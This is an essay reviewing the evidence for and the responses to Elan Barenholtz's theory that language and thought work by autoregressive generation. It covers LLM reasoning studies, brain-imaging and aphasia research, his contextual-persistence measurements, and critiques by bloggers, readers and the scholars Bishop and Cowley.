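Barenholtz's reply doesn't compare human mistakes with model mistakes, so its explanation of Apple's results is a hypothesis. He also weakened it after a commenter objected. In a postscript, he agreed that people solve such puzzles with visual imagination or pen and paper, and he added "Maybe not" to the title. If so, a model that fails at the Tower of Hanoi isn't stopping where a person would, because a person would use one of these aids to continue.

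Drożdż and Heilbron compared people with LLMs on a simpler task. They gave 48 people the tidying stories, with 40 seconds to read each one and 15 seconds to answer. When people had to supply the location themselves, accuracy fell from 87% for one object in one place to 65% for three objects with interleaved moves. Smaller models also got worse as the stories got more complicated. Two LLMs with about 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, stayed close to perfect throughout, although they too had learned from human writing.

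The human errors don't fit his explanation very well either. The number of things to keep track of made a significant difference, but how recently an object had been mentioned did not. Still, the stories are only a few sentences long, which may be too short for recency to matter.

### Reasoning by late 2026

Apple tested models from early 2025. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how closely computers can approximate the best solution to many optimization problems. The proof has a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

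If human habits of giving up had capped what LLMs can do, no LLM would have got that far. But although Barenholtz called the training data "the bottleneck" in the 2025 essay, he also said that nothing stops people from building models that keep our language and escape our memory limits, perhaps with a different kind of training data. Training on whether an answer was correct arguably uses data of that kind, since the signal no longer comes from what people happened to write.

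The proof suggests that generating tokens can support very long and exact reasoning, which supports Barenholtz's general view of what sequences can do. It doesn't change the dispute over world models. It also can't show that Moshkovitz and her colleagues think by continuing sequences, for the same reason that fluent prose couldn't.

### Language and thought in the brain

Evidence from people is older and more direct. Fedorenko, Behr and Kanwisher (2011), in *Functional specificity for high-level linguistic processing in the human brain*, located each volunteer's language regions by comparing brain activity for sentences with activity for strings of nonsense words. They then scanned the same regions while the volunteers did arithmetic, held items in memory, performed tasks that require mental control, or listened to music. Most regions responded weakly or not at all.

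Brain damage can show whether a region is necessary for a task, which scans can't. Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, studied three men with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain injury. The men had great trouble with sentences whose word order determines who did what to whom. Yet they could tell 59 − 13 from 13 − 59 and solve problems with brackets, which depend on order and structure much as those sentences do.

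Barenholtz can accept both studies. He already treats language as one system among several, and he writes in his postscript to the Apple essay that some cognitive tasks need more than language. The studies are harder to reconcile with any stronger reading, in which thinking is mostly autoregressive language generation. He can still propose that arithmetic is autoregressive in some code of its own. Neither study tests that, because they show whether and where a task gets done, not how the brain generates the next step.

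### How far back language reaches

The theory also requires earlier words to keep influencing later ones over long stretches. The main evidence for this claim comes from Barenholtz, who proposed it. His measurements of contextual persistence are meant to establish it, and he is the sole author of the paper, whose code is public.

The long-range dependence in the paper comes mostly from the content of earlier sentences. Barenholtz compared intact text with versions in which he shuffled or reversed the order of the sentences but kept each sentence whole. Sentence order mattered at short range but had almost no effect beyond about 100 tokens. A speaker who remembered a rough summary of the conversation but not the order of its topics could produce the same pattern. Such a summary is close to the separate store that Barenholtz wants to do without.

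He also removed earlier sentences one at a time. Removing a sentence more than 500 tokens back made the target harder to predict in 55 to 60% of cases. Random effects alone would give about 50%, so most distant sentences individually have very little effect on the prediction.

The exponent depends somewhat on how he measures surprise, rising from 1.04 with perplexity, the scale used in the main analysis, to 1.18 with the logarithm of the probability. On the logarithmic scale, each tenfold step back in the text contributes about a third less than the one before.

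Nine of the ten collections are writing or prepared talks. The tenth, the Buckeye corpus of spontaneous English conversation, is the closest to what the theory describes but gives the weakest support. In that corpus, a curve with a fixed scale fits almost as well as the power law, and one of the fitted curves has a cutoff at around 276 tokens. The sample is only 26 documents, so the cutoff may well be noise. A larger collection of ordinary conversation would test the theory better than more novels and TED talks.

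## How viewers, commentators and scholars responded

Most of the reactions on record are to Barenholtz's essays and short clips, not the long interviews. There are none to an MLST interview because MLST has no episode with him. The reactions range from likes and insults to one full academic paper.

### Audience numbers and praise

*Curt Jaimungal*, a profile of the host by the public broadcaster WGBH, says Theories of Everything has 500,000 subscribers. That figure is for the whole show, so it doesn't show how many people watched the Barenholtz interview or agreed with it. One of Barenholtz's posts on X, about the structure that LLMs reveal in language, had over 66,000 views and nearly 1,000 likes, according to SuperX's *Get live statistics and analysis of Elan Barenholtz, Ph.D.'s profile on X*. The SuperX page reads like advertising copy, so its numbers are only a rough guide.

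Barenholtz's essays got much less attention than the interviews. Twelve posts on his Substack from June 2025 to February 2026 had between 14 and 33 likes each. "The End of the World (Models)" had the most comments, with 24. The commenters chose both to subscribe and to comment, so their opinions aren't reliable evidence of what a typical listener thought.

Jaimungal called the interview "One of my favorite podcasts in a while" on a page that offers the full episode to paying subscribers. Bownds was just as enthusiastic in April 2025, two months before the interview, but reprinted a passage from Barenholtz without giving a reason for liking it.

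### A hostile blog post

On 25 June 2025 the X account vitrupo shared a clip from Barenholtz's talk on memory. The clip led Ludditus to watch the talk and, on 5 July, publish a long post attacking it. Much of the post is abuse, including a complaint that Barenholtz wears a kippah, but it also contains an argument.

In high school, Ludditus sometimes remembered how a page of the physics handbook looked without having memorized the words. Ludditus could then use that image, sometimes with images of equations, to work out what a law was. In the post, Ludditus asks how this is not visual memory, and complains that describing memory as generation doesn't explain how the brain generates the pictures.

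The complaint about the missing explanation is fair. The handbook is good evidence that the brain keeps specific details, because a generator working only from what physics books usually look like could easily produce a plausible equation with the wrong exponent. But, as with the Pledge of Allegiance, the brain needn't keep those details as a finished copy, so the example doesn't refute Barenholtz. Asking people about things they couldn't guess, such as whether an equation was on the left or right page, would show how much detail survives, but not what form it takes in the brain.

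Ludditus also finds the talk's practical side empty. Barenholtz wants to help people perform better on tasks that depend on memory, but admits he has no clear idea how. He does suggest an experiment that would give people instructions, repeat or insert something partway through, and measure how well they carry the instructions out.

Most of the post is a conversation with the chatbot Claude, which Ludditus consulted after admitting to being unable to refute or embrace the theory. Claude said that the theory fits current neuroscience remarkably well. Barenholtz believes, roughly, that the brain generates memories by predicting the next piece of a sequence, but a few answers later Claude said that it does not. So the chatbot was endorsing the much older idea that people reconstruct their memories. By the end, Ludditus was "torn between rejecting and embracing" the theory.

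### Objections from readers and from Levin

A reader of Barenholtz's Substack asked how next-token prediction could explain scientists who invent new symbol systems, such as complex numbers or Feynman diagrams. The reader's own answer was that when something in the world doesn't fit the existing symbols, people experiment and then rebuild the symbols. This describes much of science well, but it doesn't follow that a text model can only rearrange what it has read. People introduced complex numbers using words and notation they already had, and the AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture contains a construction that was new to specialists.

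Another reader was happy to accept being an LLM but was "getting impatient to see some actual research". Someone else defended Barenholtz by pointing out that Darwin took 23 years to publish. Barenholtz said he didn't want to wait that long, that much of the evidence already existed, and that he was trying to think of "killer experiments". His 2026 papers on contextual persistence and word statistics partly address the complaint, although neither contains such an experiment on how people speak.

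Phillip Hart, replying to Barenholtz's May 2026 essay at the Institute of Art and Ideas, argued from how children learn. They hear "mummy" and "daddy" used for particular people, start using the words themselves, and only then notice how such words combine with others. On this view the structure that LLMs use comes last, and every generation of learners partly rebuilds it. Hart's best example is Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created largely among themselves after new schools brought them together. They could not have learned it from the statistics of an existing body of signing, because there wasn't one. Barenholtz could answer that a language runs on its own structure once it exists, but he would still need another explanation for how it started.

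Levin's response was friendlier and more practical. In the Thoughtforms Life conversation, he proposed looking for language-like behavior in systems small enough to measure, and suggested Copycat, an old analogy-making program by Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell. They disagreed about what such work would find. Barenholtz suspected that artificial agents left to communicate would never develop a language, because language is too good to appear in a contrived setting. Levin suspected that language arises more easily than people think. They agreed to meet again and decide what to program, which suggests that Levin was seriously interested but not that he accepted the claim about human speech.

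### Roy Harris and the language myth

The fullest response is a paper by J. Mark Bishop, an emeritus professor at Goldsmiths, University of London, and Stephen Cowley, an emeritus professor at the University of Southern Denmark. They dated it June 2026 and describe it as under review. They work from the 2026 essay, not the interviews, and interpret it using the ideas of Roy Harris, an Oxford linguist who spent decades attacking what he called the language myth, the idea that words are a code with fixed meanings and that communication succeeds when it copies a thought from one mind into another.

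Harris's alternative, Integrationism, treats language as something people do together in a particular situation. Suppose two people are carrying a table and one of them says "door". Whether the other should stop, turn or reach for the handle depends on where they are standing and what they are trying to do, not on the dictionary definition. The word has succeeded if they get the table through. For Harris, signs have no fixed value outside such occasions. People use them to coordinate what they do next, and the speakers' bodies are part of how signs work.

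Bishop and Cowley think Barenholtz can fill some gaps that Harris left, including why a sign invites a response at all. An LLM assigns probabilities to many possible continuations of any text, and Bishop and Cowley take this to be the mechanism behind Harris's observation. In Barenholtz's chair example, the people in the room determine which continuation follows.

They attribute this openness to words having no fixed reference, which doesn't really work, because a word can refer to something specific and still be continued in many ways. "Paris" refers to one city about as reliably as any word refers to anything, yet it has countless continuations.

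They also argue that communication "must be bipartite", requiring at least two people, because a second participant has to settle what the sign leaves open. But an LLM settles this alone whenever it picks a token, and so does a person writing a shopping list. Earlier in the paper they grant that Harris allowed for people communicating with themselves, so "must" is too strong by their own account.

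Harris also saw no sharp boundary between words and other signs, such as pictures and gestures. Barenholtz points out that models trained on both text and images can continue a phrase with many suitable pictures, or a picture with many suitable descriptions. Bishop and Cowley call this parallel suggestive but not proof, since it reflects the models' training data. Their caution is sensible, because people had already paired many of those images with words.

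### Text as an archive

Their best idea is to treat the text that LLMs learn from as an archive left by past conversations, letters and books. The statistical patterns in it are real, and speakers draw on them but also keep changing them.

The phrase "she texted me a photo" helps correct the claim that language continues itself. No English speaker in 1950 would have expected "me a photo" after "she texted". The phrase became ordinary because people got phones that could send pictures, and nothing in the English of 1950 would have produced it. Barenholtz can reply that new experiences prompt language from outside, as he says perception does. But then the internal structure of language explains how a sentence continues better than it explains why the language has that structure.

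Bishop and Cowley use Barenholtz's own example of the clay tablets to argue that the statistics leave out how people in the lost civilization used the symbols. The symbols' meaning depended on that use, which the archaeologists cannot observe. Cowley adds that the statistics can't account for an act as simple as saying boo to a goose.

A more important claim is that people can be right as well as fluent. "Turn left at the church" fits almost any conversation about directions, but it is right only if the road is there. Bishop and Cowley hold that no process driven by the archive can be answerable to the world in this way, and that scaling up the models won't change this.

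This is persuasive for a system that learns only from old text, but less so for current LLMs, which also learn from whether their answers were correct. During this training, the model is corrected by something outside the archive, which Bishop and Cowley don't discuss. They could reply that the correction comes from people and the world, as they said it must. But they would then be conceding that a machine can learn from such correction, so the limit they describe applies to archives and not necessarily to AI.

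They also overstate their support. They call it significant evidence that four independent lines of inquiry have reached similar conclusions: Barenholtz's essay, a paper by Cowley, a forthcoming paper by the philosopher S. Pinna, and their own paper. But their paper is about Barenholtz and has Cowley as a co-author, so it can't be independent of either of them, although they argue in a footnote that it is.

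### The reply at the Institute of Art and Ideas

A reader's reply posted beneath Barenholtz's essay on 3 June 2026, under the name "John Bishop 1", looks like an earlier version of the paper. The two share a joke about the pinball player in the song by The Who, the philosopher John Searle's remark that a simulated rainstorm makes nobody wet, and several nearly identical sentences. J. Mark Bishop almost certainly wrote the reply, though neither text says so.

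The reply is more critical than the paper. It argues that Harris would have seen the structure Barenholtz describes as part of a record of language, not of language itself, and would probably have called rebuilding meaning from that record a category error. It also objects that Barenholtz brings in the body too late, after language has already set the conditions for action. The reply considers it still unresolved whether the theory captures what Harris meant by joint activity or only imitates its surface.

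The paper turns the objection about the record into one of Barenholtz's contributions, a theory of the archive. Cowley joined the project after commenting on a draft, which may explain the change of tone. But the reconciliation depends on restating Barenholtz's claim. Bishop and Cowley say that "structure of language" should be read as shorthand for the statistics of a body of text, though Barenholtz thinks the structure also drives speech in living people. The theory they add to Harris is therefore weaker than Barenholtz's own, and probably easier to defend.

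Barenholtz has since moved a little closer to them on the role of the body. *LLMs show that perception doesn’t reveal reality* argues that the brain exists to produce useful behavior, and that how far away a door looks is a cue for how to move through it. This puts action at the center of perception, although he doesn't present it as an answer to Bishop.

### Linguists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers

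No press coverage of the interviews has turned up, nor has any other scholarly paper about the theory. Researchers rarely publish replies to podcasts, so the lack of responses is weak evidence of what they think. Many are debating the same questions with other people. For example, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) answer 25 commentators from linguistics, neuroscience, computer science and neighboring fields who responded to their article on what language models can teach linguists.

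*Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), part of this wider debate, makes an argument that bears directly on Barenholtz. It cites experiments in which LLMs did not distinguish normal English from English written backward. Children, by contrast, don't seem to learn rules that depend only on word order. Noam Chomsky's standard example is turning "The man who is tall is happy" into a question. A simple rule would move the first "is" to the front and give "Is the man who tall is happy?", but children move the one that belongs to the main clause. The paper concludes that LLMs reveal nothing about the mental structures children use to acquire language.

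That conclusion is too sweeping, since a model's success can still show what information a text contains. But if backward English also has the structure needed to continue itself, then that structure isn't enough to make a language people can naturally speak. The brain must contribute its own constraints, and Barenholtz doesn't identify them in his argument from LLMs.

Barenholtz has a possible reply in his Substack comments, where he lists an "arrow of time" among the signs of autoregression, meaning that LLMs predict text better forward than backward. Both findings could be true if the forward advantage is small, but a small advantage would not explain why children learn one kind of rule and not the other.

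In *Human brains track who did what to whom*, Dolan (2026) reports a brain-imaging study suggesting that people and LLMs organize meaning differently when it depends on word order, as in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". Since Barenholtz counts similarities between brains and LLMs as evidence, he also needs to explain differences like this one.
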